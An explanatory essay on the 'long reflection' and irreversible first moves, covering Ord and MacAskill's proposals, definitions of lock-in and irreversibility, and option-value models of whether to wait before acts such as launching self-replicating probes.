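# Permitting or forbidding irreversible first moves before collective deliberation ends

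## The plan to deliberate first, and the acts that could pre-empt it

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, would put off irreversible acts while it works out what it values. The philosopher William MacAskill described the idea in interviews in 2018, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, discussed it more fully in his 2020 book, *The Precipice*. *Quotes about the long reflection*, by the forum writer MichaelA (2020), collects early statements of the idea, including MacAskill's remark that Aristotle thought slavery was justified, even though he was brilliant and took ethics very seriously. If he could be so wrong, people alive now are probably making equally serious mistakes, and a civilisation that committed its whole future to present opinion might never be able to correct them.

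The problem is that a country, a company or a small group with the means could act before collective deliberation ends, and some acts would settle questions still under deliberation. An act that does both is a first move.

### Safety, then reflection, then action

Ord divides humanity's strategy into three phases: reaching existential security, reflecting, and only then setting about achieving its potential. In the 2020 interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, from 80,000 Hours, he described this in everyday terms as putting out the fires, fitting alarms and sprinklers, working out how best to use the available resources, and then using them.

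An existential catastrophe, in Ord's sense, destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a permanent tyranny. *What is existential security?*, a forum post built around passages from Ord's book, defines existential security as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". The risk has to stay low because it compounds. Ord put the risk for this century at about one in six. If it stayed at that level for ten centuries, humanity would have a 16% chance, or (5/6)¹⁰, of avoiding such a catastrophe. Even a risk of one in 10,000 per year would leave only about a 37% chance over 10,000 years. Keeping the total risk over that period to 1% would require an annual risk of roughly one in a million.

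Once that was achieved, the reflection could begin. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that it would take up questions such as how to govern a growing number of planets, whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common or diverge, and whether separate civilisations would need some kind of constitution to stop them from making war on each other. People with other things to do could ignore the conversation. MacAskill imagines a more strenuous process, in which perhaps 10 billion people debate what is of value. He would have AI systems supply arguments while people judged right and wrong for themselves, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to simply tell the AI systems to find out what is right and then do it, because that would also close off options.

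Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours asked whether this deliberation would just turn into politics. Ord granted that present political discourse falls far short of his standard of a consensus that people in a thousand years would still accept. If disagreements could not be resolved, he would settle for the best achievable compromise. MacAskill has suggested one possible compromise, which is to divide the universe into ten billion shares, one per person, and let people trade. He expects this would turn out fairly well, but worries that if ethics has a correct answer, many shareholders might miss it.

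Proposals for the length of the reflection differ by orders of magnitude. Ord guesses centuries or more, and longer before a project such as settling other galaxies. MacAskill suggested 10,000 years in one interview and perhaps a million in another. The large numbers look less odd given how long civilisation might last. If it lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same fraction of that span as seven hours is of an eighty-year life. But these are guesses (Ord uses the word), not based on any estimate of how fast moral inquiry moves.

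Ord expects life and progress in most areas to continue during the reflection, and compares this period to the Renaissance. He would allow bold steps before the reflection ends, but wants enough confidence in the broad shape of the goal before each step that could lock in a substantial part of the future. A reader of MichaelA feared that only a totalitarian world government could enforce such a pause. MichaelA replied that the pause covers only acts that, given what we know so far, might turn out to be major and irreversible mistakes. MichaelA did not think anyone had a detailed plan for stopping a determined party from committing such an act.

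MacAskill has since placed the long reflection inside a broader idea, viatopia (roughly, "by way of this place"), a state of society from which people can steer towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He contrasts it with utopianism, which picks the destination now, and with fixing whichever problem is most urgent. A teenager with no idea what career to follow can still see that a good education will help, and MacAskill thinks some things would help societies in the same way: material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to coordinate, and a very low risk of catastrophe. His list also includes keeping options open, but only as one item among several. The long reflection is therefore one candidate for viatopia, and the concept alone does not require a pause on irreversible acts. The case for pausing depends on whether society could still steer towards a near-best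 future after the act.

### A few rules to hold in the meantime

Either plan needs some rules during deliberation. A minimal framework is a short set of binding rules meant to keep the peace and prevent catastrophe while other questions of value remain undecided.

People can accept such a framework without agreeing on much else. A devout Catholic and a utilitarian who hopes to fill the galaxy with happy minds want different futures, but both lose if humanity dies out or a third faction seizes control next year. Under the framework, each gives up the chance to impose a vision on others in return for some protection against others doing the same. MacAskill looks for commitments that seem good on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge of the world, more empathy, more time and more cooperation. The framework doesn't appeal equally to everyone. Lukas Gloor, whose essay MichaelA excerpts,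 writes from the standpoint of people who care most about preventing terrible outcomes, and argues that on that view careful deliberators were never the main danger.

Ord's guiding principle in *The Precipice* is to minimise lock-in, binding the future as little as possible. He recognises that keeping most options open means closing a few, such as humanity's option of destroying itself. He finds the rule "lock in only the minimising of lock-in" elegant, but thinks it would probably be better to delay the dangerous options or require a large supermajority for them, without ruling them out. He allows that later generations might, after long thought, have good reason to choose even extinction.

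In *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?*, a contribution to the United Nations' Human Development Report, Ord (2022) uses constitutions as his model. In a passage reprinted in *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, he points out that national constitutions have constrained people for hundreds of years and include the means of their own amendment. This is some evidence that rules can be both durable and revisable. It is weaker evidence for humanity as a whole, because national constitutions have courts and police to enforce them.

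### Lock-in and path-dependence

The researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in by its effect on what one could predict. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if two conditions hold:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After it, the uncertainty is much smaller, and far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability.

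Suppose ten rival value systems each have a one-in-ten chance of guiding civilisation in the far future. Then one alliance wins a war, and the chances of eight of them drop to almost nothing. The war was a lock-in event, even though two value systems remain and the victors may keep changing the laws every year. The definition does not require lock-in to be bad, so an event that permanently secured freedom of speech would also count.

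In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows but still finds the word "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a state that nobody can leave, but in many of the cases that worry him, the people in power could change course at any time and never do. Defining the term as mere persistence does not help much, since a society that alternates forever between boom and bust keeps changing but stays within a narrow range of paths. The definition also has no sharp boundary, because "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree.

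He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which he reserves for effects that could easily have failed to occur, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change the expected value of the future. It differs mostly in emphasis from "lock-in" as Finnveden and colleagues define it, and "lock-in" does no harm if it means a large drop in the number of likely outcomes rather than that change is impossible.

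On one of MacAskill's arguments, a minimal framework meant to keep questions open could end up settling them. He describes a world government whose leaders can secure their position for only ten years, but use those years to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He suggests that rules might grow in the same way, with the world committing to a few minimal moral norms that gradually lead to something far more thorough. He gives this possibility only one sentence, so it is more a warning than a developed argument. His nearest historical example is the United States Constitution, whose liberal values have lasted in recognisable form and might last far longer if the country wins the race to superintelligence.

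### Why the choices may arrive together

Forethought gives a reason to expect that star travel, the redesign of minds and the creation of new ones will arrive close together, so humanity may be unable to take the questions they raise in turn. MacAskill assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, is at least reasonably likely within the lifetimes of people now living. In August 2025 he cited forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus that put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Such systems could do research, including research on better AI, so technology would advance explosively, and many of the relevant inventions would come within years or decades.

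The compression looks most surprising for space settlement. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. But one minute of that output equals tens of millions of years of human energy use at today's rate, so it is a small amount only for a civilisation that can capture a good part of the sun's light. The early date for space settlement therefore depends on an industrial explosion as well as on clever machines, and someone who doubts the industrial explosion should expect a longer wait.

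MacAskill's overall guess is that this century will eliminate about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through things other than human extinction or AI takeover. Even a much smaller figure would be a problem for Ord's sequence, in which humanity first becomes secure, then reflects, then acts. If the technologies arrive close together, some parties will be able to act before the reflection has properly started, and possibly before humanity is secure. AI might speed up deliberation too, but it is less clear that this would help where the parties simply want different things, or that a party in the lead would be willing to listen.

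Four kinds of first move stand out:

- In space settlement, one party occupies other worlds or star systems, and if holding them is much cheaper than taking them, the first division of territory could last indefinitely.
- A self-replicating probe builds copies of itself from material at its destination and sends them on, so that a single launch could spread one party's design across a vast region.
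- Through radical self-modification, people could fix their own beliefs or preferences so firmly that no later argument would move them.
- By creating successor minds, digital or biological, one generation could choose what the future holders of power or moral standing will want.

Suppose the world has adopted a minimal framework that outlaws aggressive war and the weapons most likely to end civilisation, but does not mention any of the four acts. A group ready to launch a probe argues that whatever the rules do not forbid, they permit. Its opponents reply that the rules exist to keep exactly this sort of question open. The obvious fix is a temporary ban, but the group objects that a ban favours everyone whose idea of a good future involves staying at home. It is therefore disputed both whether the framework permits what it does not mention and whether a temporary ban can be neutral between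 the parties.

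## What makes an act foreclose options rather than merely hard to reverse

Anyone drafting a temporary ban on irreversible acts would first have to specify which acts count, because in one sense they all do. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working and can't get the afternoon back. Waiting is irreversible too. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody will have the oil when they otherwise would have. Ordinary economic and cultural change is irreversible in the same way, so a ban that used this sense of the word would cover everything people do.

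One can just as easily conclude that nothing is irreversible. Pols and Romijn (2013) note in *Irreversible Social Change* that, with enough time, energy and resources, people could in principle undo the effects of any change. They want a definition that covers some changes but not all, since a word that applies to everything or to nothing cannot guide policy.

The useful distinction among first moves is between those that are only hard to undo and those that foreclose options by taking them away from other people or later generations.

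### Three senses of the word

Scientists who rely on the word "irreversible" usually don't define it. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 articles in which reversibility or irreversibility played a substantial part and found that about three quarters defined neither term.

In *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), the philosopher Neil Manson distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the term. He identifies what kinds of thing each sense applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement.

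In thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, "irreversible" is a neutral term. Ink that spreads through a glass of water does not separate out again, and Buhr and colleagues note that no real process is completely reversible. Doctors call damage irreversible when the patient will not recover, as with brain tissue killed by a stroke, so they have in mind a healthy state to which the patient would ideally return. Economists call an investment irreversible when the investor cannot get the money back. Sunstein lists advertising as an example, and to some extent office equipment, which sells second-hand for much less than it cost. Buying bonds is reversible by comparison.

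None of these senses identifies foreclosing acts by itself. The thermodynamic sense would include the tennis game. The economic sense would include spending a billion dollars on a launch site that is never used, which leaves everyone else about as free as before. The medical sense comes closest, because it concerns a lost capacity, but it depends on knowing what a healthy patient is like. People don't agree on what a healthy civilisation would be like in 10,000 years, and working that out is a large part of the purpose of the long reflection.

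### Lost flexibility and unique losses

Sunstein thinks that environmentalists who warn of irreversible harm have two different concerns. One is lost flexibility. When people don't know how much harm an act would do but expect to know more later, it can be worth giving something up to keep the choice open. Economists call the value of what people can learn by waiting "quasi-option value." Sunstein's example is that many people would go to some trouble to keep the possibility of having another child, even if they aren't sure they want one.

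The other concern is the loss of something unique. Someone who values a wild river for its origins and history will not accept an artificial watercourse as a replacement, however good the copy. Sunstein argues that people don't value an endangered species in the same way as they value money. He does not conclude that unique things are infinitely valuable, since people will pay only so much to protect the species.

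He thinks climate change is better understood in terms of flexibility, and extinction in terms of uniqueness. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) applies both ideas to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics.

First moves divide in a similar way. If one country claimed a thousand star systems before anyone had agreed how to share them, the main loss would be flexibility, since one lifeless system may be about as good as another. If people redesigned themselves so thoroughly that no unmodified humans remained, something unique would be lost, and some people would regret this even if they were certain the new humans would be happier. Better information can settle worries about lost flexibility, but it helps much less with the loss of something unique, because knowing everything about a thing does not make it replaceable.

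On either account, a loss can be permanent without being a reason for alarm, as with a wisdom tooth. The political theorist Kai Spiekermann (2019), in *Irreversible Losses*, asks why people worry more about losing the Great Barrier Reef than about filling in a local pond, when the loss of the pond might be just as irreversible. He thinks an answer requires a substantial theory of what future generations will value. But nobody knows what those generations will consider a good life, and Spiekermann takes this uncertainty as a reason to avoid irreversible losses, because they remove options that may matter more to later people than to us. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, adds that people also have reasons to want some things preserved beyond their own lives. Uncertainty about future values is a good argument for caution in general, but it also makes it harder to tell which irreversible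 losses matter most.

### Five questions to ask of an act

Aviel Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, ranging from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion. He considers how long an act's impacts last, the cost of revoking it, and whether what it destroyed has a substitute. Whether something has a substitute depends on whether people value the exact thing or the function it performs. If the Eiffel Tower collapsed, an identical tower would satisfy most tourists, but Pols and Romijn point out that people can also value the original for itself. They worry that a definition based on function would miss this.

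Pols and Romijn also argue that a change is always reversible or irreversible *for* someone. On their definition, a change is irreversible for a party if three things are true:

- Its effects will probably last for the party's lifetime or longer.
- The party does not have the means to undo them and cannot acquire them.
- The change destroys something that the party has reason to think irreplaceable, or creates something that the party has reason to think has no equivalent.

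A new law can be irreversible for a citizen even if the government can easily repeal it. When Tanzania leased land to foreign investors for 99 years, the country could expect to get it back, but the smallholders affected could not expect to live to see that.

A party's lifetime works less well as a measure of permanence for first moves. Someone who expected to live for a million years could call a thousand-year loss temporary, and humanity as a whole could say the same of almost any loss short of extinction. Stating the duration in years is clearer, and people can then argue about whether it is too long.

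These criteria all concern whether anyone could undo the act. They leave out MacAskill's point that people in power may be able to change course at any time and never do. Sunstein cites a mild example from a 1989 court opinion by Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice. The case concerned whether a court should halt a project when officials had not properly studied its environmental effects. Breyer reasoned that officials are less likely to abandon a project once it is nearly finished, partly because people are reluctant to tear down what they have built. A study completed at that point is less likely to change their decision, even though they could still demolish the project.

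Putting these ideas together gives five questions:

1. Can anyone physically undo the act, or supply a substitute that the people affected would accept?
2. What would that cost?
3. Who could do it: the party that acted, the people affected, or only someone else?
4. How long will the effects last if nobody intervenes, and how long will it remain possible to intervene?
5. Does the act remove the people who would want to undo it, or their motives for doing so?

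The first question covers substitutes because a partial remedy may not be enough. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if the available remedies are inadequate.

### Whose options the act closes

A monk who takes lifelong vows gives up options that were his own. If he also blocks up the village well, he takes options from his neighbours, which is objectionable even if digging a new well would be easier than leaving the monastery. This is why Pols and Romijn distinguish the party that starts a change from the party it affects. The dispute is about justice when the two are different, but anyone who wants to interfere with a change that affects only the person who starts it has to answer a charge of paternalism.

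The line between the two is less clear when the person has power over others. A private citizen who arranges never to doubt a religion bears most of the loss, but if a ruler who may live for thousands of years does the same, everyone under that ruler loses the chance to persuade the government otherwise.

An act that forecloses options is not necessarily wrong. Irreversible changes can be improvements, as Pols and Romijn illustrate with education. They also deny that having more options is always better, which fits Ord's willingness to restrict humanity's option of destroying itself. Sometimes we cannot use irreversibility to choose between acts. If the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes, and the only way to save the antelopes is to kill the tigers, a species will disappear whatever anyone does.

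### The test applied to seven cases

The entries below assume roughly typical cases. The probe is self-replicating, and somebody has deliberately made the fixed belief immune to argument.

| Act | Can anyone undo it, and at what cost? | Who could? | How long does it last? | Does it remove people or motives? | Whose options does it close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | Mostly, at high cost; anything unique in the flooded valley is gone | The state | Decades or centuries | Slightly, as people come to rely on its water and power | Mainly local people's |
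| Species extinction | Not at present | Nobody now | Permanently, unless technology changes this | No; people may still want the species back | Everyone's, including later generations' |
| Constitution | Yes; the political cost depends on its amendment rules | Later citizens, if enough of them agree | Up to centuries so far | Usually not, though it may shape what people want | Later citizens' |
| Moon base | Yes, at high cost | Its owner | As long as someone maintains it | No | Few, unless it occupies a scarce site |
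| Interstellar probe | Perhaps, by a recall signal; otherwise only by catching or fighting it | At first, the party that launched it | Possibly as long as civilisation | Possibly, if it fills the destination with minds that share its builders' aims | Those of everyone who might have wanted another use for the destination |
| Fixed belief | Perhaps, with the technology that fixed it | Probably only other people, against the believer's will | The believer's lifetime, which could be very long | Yes | The believer's, and other people's if the believer has power |
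| New sentient being | Only by killing it | Anyone able to kill it | Its lifetime, and those of any descendants | It adds someone with a motive to prevent the undoing | Those of people who must now share resources or power with it |

The dam and the Moon base are mostly just expensive to undo. Causing extinction forecloses options by any of the definitions above, and so does launching a self-replicating probe that nobody can recall. The fixed belief shows why the fifth question is necessary, because the believer would refuse to use the technology to reverse the belief even if it were available.

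A constitution could foreclose options or merely be hard to reverse, depending on who enforces it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how a dominant power might make one permanent. It would build an AGI whose goal was to enforce the constitution, give the AGI authority over military and police robots, and store copies of the original system in several places. The original could then check later versions whenever they had learned enough that their goals might have drifted. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. An ordinary constitution might have the same text, including an amendment clause, but it relies on judges and soldiers who can be persuaded and who eventually retire.

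The probe is also hard to classify. If it travels at 99% of the speed of light towards a star 100 light-years away, a radio signal travels only slightly faster, so an order to stop would reach it before it arrived only if sent within about a year of launch. After that, the people who launched it would have to rely on its having been built to obey instructions at its destination. Forethought's version of such a spacecraft would build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. This keeps options open for whoever can send those instructions, but not necessarily for everyone else.

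Creating a sentient being fits the test worst. Killing it might return the world to something like its earlier physical state, but it would wrong the new being and would not give its creators back the choice they had before. Irreversibility here comes mainly from what people owe the being, so two people who agree on all the physical facts could disagree about whether the act is reversible.

Duration raises a similar difficulty. Buhr and colleagues reproduce two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Under the older one, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change took. The newer one compares recovery time with "the time scale of interest". Damage that takes 50 years to do and 500 to heal is irreversible on the older definition. On the newer one, it is irreversible to someone planning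 a century ahead but reversible to someone planning 10,000 years ahead. Advocates of a long reflection who think in tens of thousands of years would therefore have to tolerate some very long-lasting mistakes, or explain why they apply a shorter timescale to first moves than to deliberation.

New technology can also change an answer. Some people hope to bring back extinct species, and if they succeed, extinction will become somewhat more reversible, at least for anyone who accepts the new animals as the same species. Buhr and colleagues also point out that reversibility often depends on cost and public support. Calling a change irreversible is therefore partly a decision that undoing it isn't worth the money. The five questions help show where two people disagree, but someone still has to choose a threshold.

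### How reversible steps add up

An act can look harmless on all five questions and still belong to a series that ends in lock-in. The simplest example is "lock-in escape velocity" in MacAskill's essay for Forethought, where the leaders of a world government use each period of secure power to obtain one twice as long, and so could keep power indefinitely. Someone who asked at the outset how long the arrangement would last would be told ten years, which might seem tolerable.

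Whether the leaders escape depends on how their risk of losing power changes over time. Suppose a government's periods in office double in length in this way, starting at ten years, and it has a 10% risk of losing power in each. It would have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving the first ten periods, which cover 10,230 years, and that chance would keep falling towards zero as more periods passed. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the chance of survival never drops below about 81%, however many periods pass. Both governments face the same risk in the first ten years, but only the second has a good chance of ruling forever.

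These figures are only illustrative, and MacAskill's argument is about motives and means. Staying in power helps people protect whatever they value, and they may think it reckless to let society fall to fascists or communists later. He gives many examples of people trying to entrench their values. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But rulers have also died, had heirs who disagreed with them, and lost wars to outsiders. MacAskill expects advanced technology to weaken all these checks. The history is strong evidence that people will try to entrench themselves, but much weaker evidence that they would succeed, because success depends on technology that does not yet exist. If he is right, the point of no return could still come well before anyone has the means of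 permanent control, because a temporary lead may be enough to obtain those means.

The same reasoning applies to the less worrying steps in the table. A Moon base is reversible, but a company that used lunar material to build launchers might be ready to send probes years before its rivals. So it makes sense to ask whether each step makes the next one easier for the party taking it, or harder for everyone else to refuse.

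A minimal framework raises this question too. MacAskill doesn't describe how minimal norms might grow into lock-in, but it could happen in steps. Governments might agree to ban engineered pandemics and create an inspectorate with the right to enter any laboratory. When AI systems become able to design dangerous viruses a few years later, the governments might let the inspectors into data centres as well, and then let the inspectorate choose its own staff to protect it from political interference. Each change answers a real danger and is formally reversible. But the inspectors can now see nearly every large project on Earth and stop any they consider unsafe, which may come to include attempts to weaken the inspectorate.

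## What waiting is worth, and when it is worth nothing

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to build on a natural area when nobody knows how valuable the area will prove. They found that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is biased towards building, even if the people deciding don't mind risk, because it leaves out the option of waiting to learn more before deciding. The argument also applies to first moves, but it doesn't always justify waiting, and sometimes waiting has no value.

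### The two-period model

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives a simple version of the model. In the first period, a person either acts (x₁ = 1) or refrains (x₁ = 0). Someone who refrains can choose again in the second period, but acting is irreversible, so x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1. The payoff is u₁(x₁) in the first period plus u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, where θ is whatever the person doesn't yet know.

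The value of acting now is V(1) = u₁(1) + E u₂(1, 1, θ), where E means the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. The value of waiting depends on what will be possible later:

- Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E max u₂(0, x₂, θ), if the person will learn the truth about θ and then choose.
- Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E u₂(0, x₂, θ), if the person can still act later but will know no more than now.
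- Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E u₂(0, 0, θ), if the choice is now or never.

The first two formulas differ only in the order of "E" and "max". Someone who learns the truth first can act in the good cases and refrain in the bad ones, while someone who learns nothing has to make the same choice in all of them. Learning can't make a person worse off on average, because they can always ignore what they learn. Quasi-option value is the difference, Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), which is the value of learning for someone who has not yet taken the irreversible step.

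Learning adds nothing to V(1), because a person who has acted has no choice left to make. The prospect of better information can therefore raise the value of waiting but not of acting. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, one should act whenever the net present value, V(1) − Vⁿ(0), is above zero. Traeger shows that this value should instead exceed the sum of the quasi-option value and what he calls the simple option value, Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0), which is the value of being able to act later even without learning anything.

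### A worked example

Suppose a group could launch a fleet of settlement ships now, for an immediate benefit of 5. The settlements will later turn out either very good (+60, with probability 0.6) or very bad (−60, with probability 0.4). If the group waits, it loses the 5 but can still launch in the second period for the same later payoff.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now, V(1) | 5 + (0.6 × 60) − (0.4 × 60) | 17 |
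| Wait and learn the truth, Vˡ(0) | (0.6 × 60) + (0.4 × 0) | 36 |
| Wait and learn nothing, Vᵖ(0) | (0.6 × 60) − (0.4 × 60) | 12 |
| Never launch, Vⁿ(0) | 0 | 0 |

The group should wait, because waiting and learning is worth 36 and launching now is worth only 17. The quasi-option value is 36 − 12 = 24. A cost-benefit analysis that compared launching now only with never launching, which is worth 0, would lead the group to launch.

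Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who studied business investment, defined option value differently, as the best result available to someone who can wait minus the best result available to someone who must decide now or never. Here that is 36 − 17 = 19. This value measures how much the group gains from being able to wait at all, while quasi-option value measures only what the learning is worth to someone who waits.

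If launching brought an immediate benefit of 30 instead of 5, launching now would be worth 42 and the group should go ahead. The quasi-option value would still be 24, but the Dixit-Pindyck value would be zero. Supporters of a pause therefore need to show more than that humanity has a lot to learn.

Quasi-option value can also be zero. If the bad outcome were +10 instead of −60, the group would launch regardless of what it learned, so the information would be useless. Delay also gains nothing if people cannot resolve their ignorance, as OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out.

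The example also shows why it matters whether an act forecloses options or can be undone at a loss. Suppose the group could recall the ships after discovering that the settlements were bad, with a loss of *c*. Launching now would then be worth 5 + 36 − 0.4*c*. This is more than 36 if *c* is below 12.5, in which case the group should launch now.

The model also doesn't support giving up the act forever. In the OECD's example of clearing a forest for farmland, waiting is better than committing to permanent preservation as long as farming might turn out to be worth more. In the launch case, a group that waits and learns nothing can still expect 12, compared with 0 if it promises never to launch.

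Little evidence shows how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about improving an Iowa lake's water, the cost of giving up a year's chance to learn more came to over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. That survey had only 158 respondents, and neither study concerned anything like a first move.

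### Does moral deliberation count as learning?

The group may not learn the truth by waiting. If deliberation finds it with probability *q*, and otherwise leaves the group as ignorant as before, waiting is worth 36*q* + 12(1 − *q*). This is more than 17 if *q* is above 5/24, or about 0.21, so deliberation would be worth waiting for even if it failed nearly four times out of five.

This threshold is low partly because the group knows when deliberation has failed. In moral debate it may not know, because a confident consensus can be wrong, as the consensus on slavery once was. Suppose deliberation always produces a verdict, which is right with probability *k* whether the settlements would be good or bad. Waiting is then worth 60*k* − 24 if the group follows the verdict, so *k* must be above about 0.68 to justify waiting. The group's present best guess, that it should launch, already has a 60%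 chance of being right. Deliberation therefore has to be only modestly more reliable than that guess, but someone has to judge whether it is.

The model also uses a strict definition of information. *Option Value and Flexibility* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) describes people who start with probabilities, receive a signal whose relation to the truth they understand, and revise the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Their possible later beliefs, weighted by likelihood, must therefore average out to their present belief, so they can expect to change their minds, but not in a particular direction on average.

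This gives a test of a proposed reflection. If the group thinks there is a 60% chance that settlement is good, it should expect a 60% chance that a process that finds the truth will approve settlement. If everyone can see that the process will almost certainly reject settlement, either 60% was too high or something other than evidence will drive the result. For example, the organisers might have picked the participants for their views, or people who wanted to leave might have lost interest in the debate.

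Some of what people might learn during a long reflection fits the model easily, such as whether digital minds can suffer or whether distant settlements tend to go to war. Purely moral questions fit less well, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner would already have drawn every conclusion that follows from its evidence and so would learn nothing just by thinking. Real people do learn by thinking, for example when they check a long proof, so this is more a defect of the idealisation than a reason to deny that moral inquiry can discover anything.

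A more serious problem arises if moral questions have no correct answers. Deliberation might then only replace one set of preferences with another, and the payoffs of +60 and −60 would depend on whose preferences the group used to calculate them. In the worst case, later people would launch only when the present group would consider the result bad, and waiting would be worth −24 to the present group.

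One possible reply is that people can be wrong about what they would want after hearing the best arguments. If the present group cares about that, it has something to find out even if there is no moral truth. But the reply works only if the group endorses the process that changes its preferences. A devout Catholic might accept the results of ten years of free debate but not those of ten generations of secular schooling, and the model doesn't determine which of these counts as learning.

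### A rival who may not wait

So far we have assumed that the opportunity to launch will still exist in the second period, but another party could take it first. *Space races*, a study of how to settle the universe quickly, raises the possibility that this competitor is another part of one's own civilisation.

Suppose the group will certainly learn the truth by waiting, but a rival may launch first, with probability *r*, and leave nothing. Waiting is then worth 36(1 − *r*), which exceeds 17 only if *r* is below about 0.53. If the group would instead lose 30 when the rival launches first, perhaps because the rival would use its new territory to dominate everyone else, waiting is worth 36 − 66*r*, and *r* must be below about 0.29.

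If deliberation has only a 50% chance of revealing the truth, these limits fall to about 0.29 when the rival leaves nothing and 0.13 when it causes a loss of 30. But a rival who left the group half of what it could have had would be no reason to hurry, because the group could expect 18 even if the rival were certain to go first, still slightly more than 17.

Like existential risk, this risk compounds over a long reflection. If a rival has a 1% chance of launching each year, the cumulative chance passes 0.29 after about 34 years and 0.53 after about 75. The risk is likely to be higher when many parties decide separately. If the rival would leave nothing, a 10,000-year reflection is worthwhile only if the annual risk is below about one in 13,000. The group's case for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can stop its rivals. An agreement that lowered *r* could make waiting the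 better choice even if deliberation got no better.

### Where the irreversibility effect fails

The basic result holds when the choice is all or nothing, as in the example. But many choices are a matter of degree, such as how many settlements to found or how many digital minds to create. Someone who does a little now can still decide later how much more to do, so better information can raise the value of acting now as well as the value of waiting.

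In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a condition for whether people should do more or less now if they expect better information before a second choice. Let *a* be how much someone does now, *p* their beliefs at the time of the second choice, *j*(*a*, *p*) the best payoff they can then expect, and *jₐ* the extra payoff from a slightly larger *a*. Better information spreads out the beliefs people may end up with, without changing their average. If *jₐ* is concave in *p*, this spreading lowers the average of *jₐ*, so people should do less now. If *jₐ* is convex, they should do more. If it is neither, the effect depends on the details of the problem.

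*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) analyzes a product that might turn out to be toxic, where the damage depends on total consumption over time. Better science has two opposite effects on how much people should consume today. It lets them manage the product better later, which makes them richer on average and so less worried about the future, a reason to consume more now. But it also makes their later exposure depend on what the science finds, and that added uncertainty is a reason to consume less now.

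Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. If *v* is the utility of later consumption, absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and absolute prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. Prudence measures how strongly a riskier future leads people to save more. Gollier and colleagues found that, for risks that are small or have two possible outcomes, better information reduces consumption today if and only if *P* is greater than 2*A*. This result leaves out irreversibility, which they added separately and which pushes towards caution. If *P* is less than 2*A*, the two effects conflict and the overall effect is uncertain.

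The condition is demanding because, under the common assumption of constant relative risk aversion, it requires risk aversion below 1, and economists' estimates range from 0.1 to 100. At exactly 1, the prospect of better information makes no difference unless the irreversibility matters.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that conditions like this are sufficient but not necessary, so people may still have reason to hold back when the condition fails. They thought the real exceptions were special cases of little practical importance. The two sides disagree partly because Gollier and colleagues asked when better information would always favour caution, whereas Narain and colleagues pointed out that it can favour caution in a particular case without always doing so.

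The effect also depends on how hard the act is to undo. In the basic model, it cannot be undone. Salanié and Treich found that if it can be undone at a cost that rises smoothly, better information may favour doing either more or less now. The argument for waiting is therefore clearest for something like a probe that nobody can recall, and weaker for a constitution that later citizens could amend with enough effort.

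Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Saphores and Carr mention this in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect* as one of the cases in which the effect may not hold. If nobody can tell how a settlement will turn out until one exists, the group in the example gains nothing from waiting. But it could run a small trial instead of launching the whole fleet. A trial that cost 10 and revealed the truth would be worth 36 − 10 = 26, which is better than launching now or waiting in ignorance, provided that the trial was reversible.

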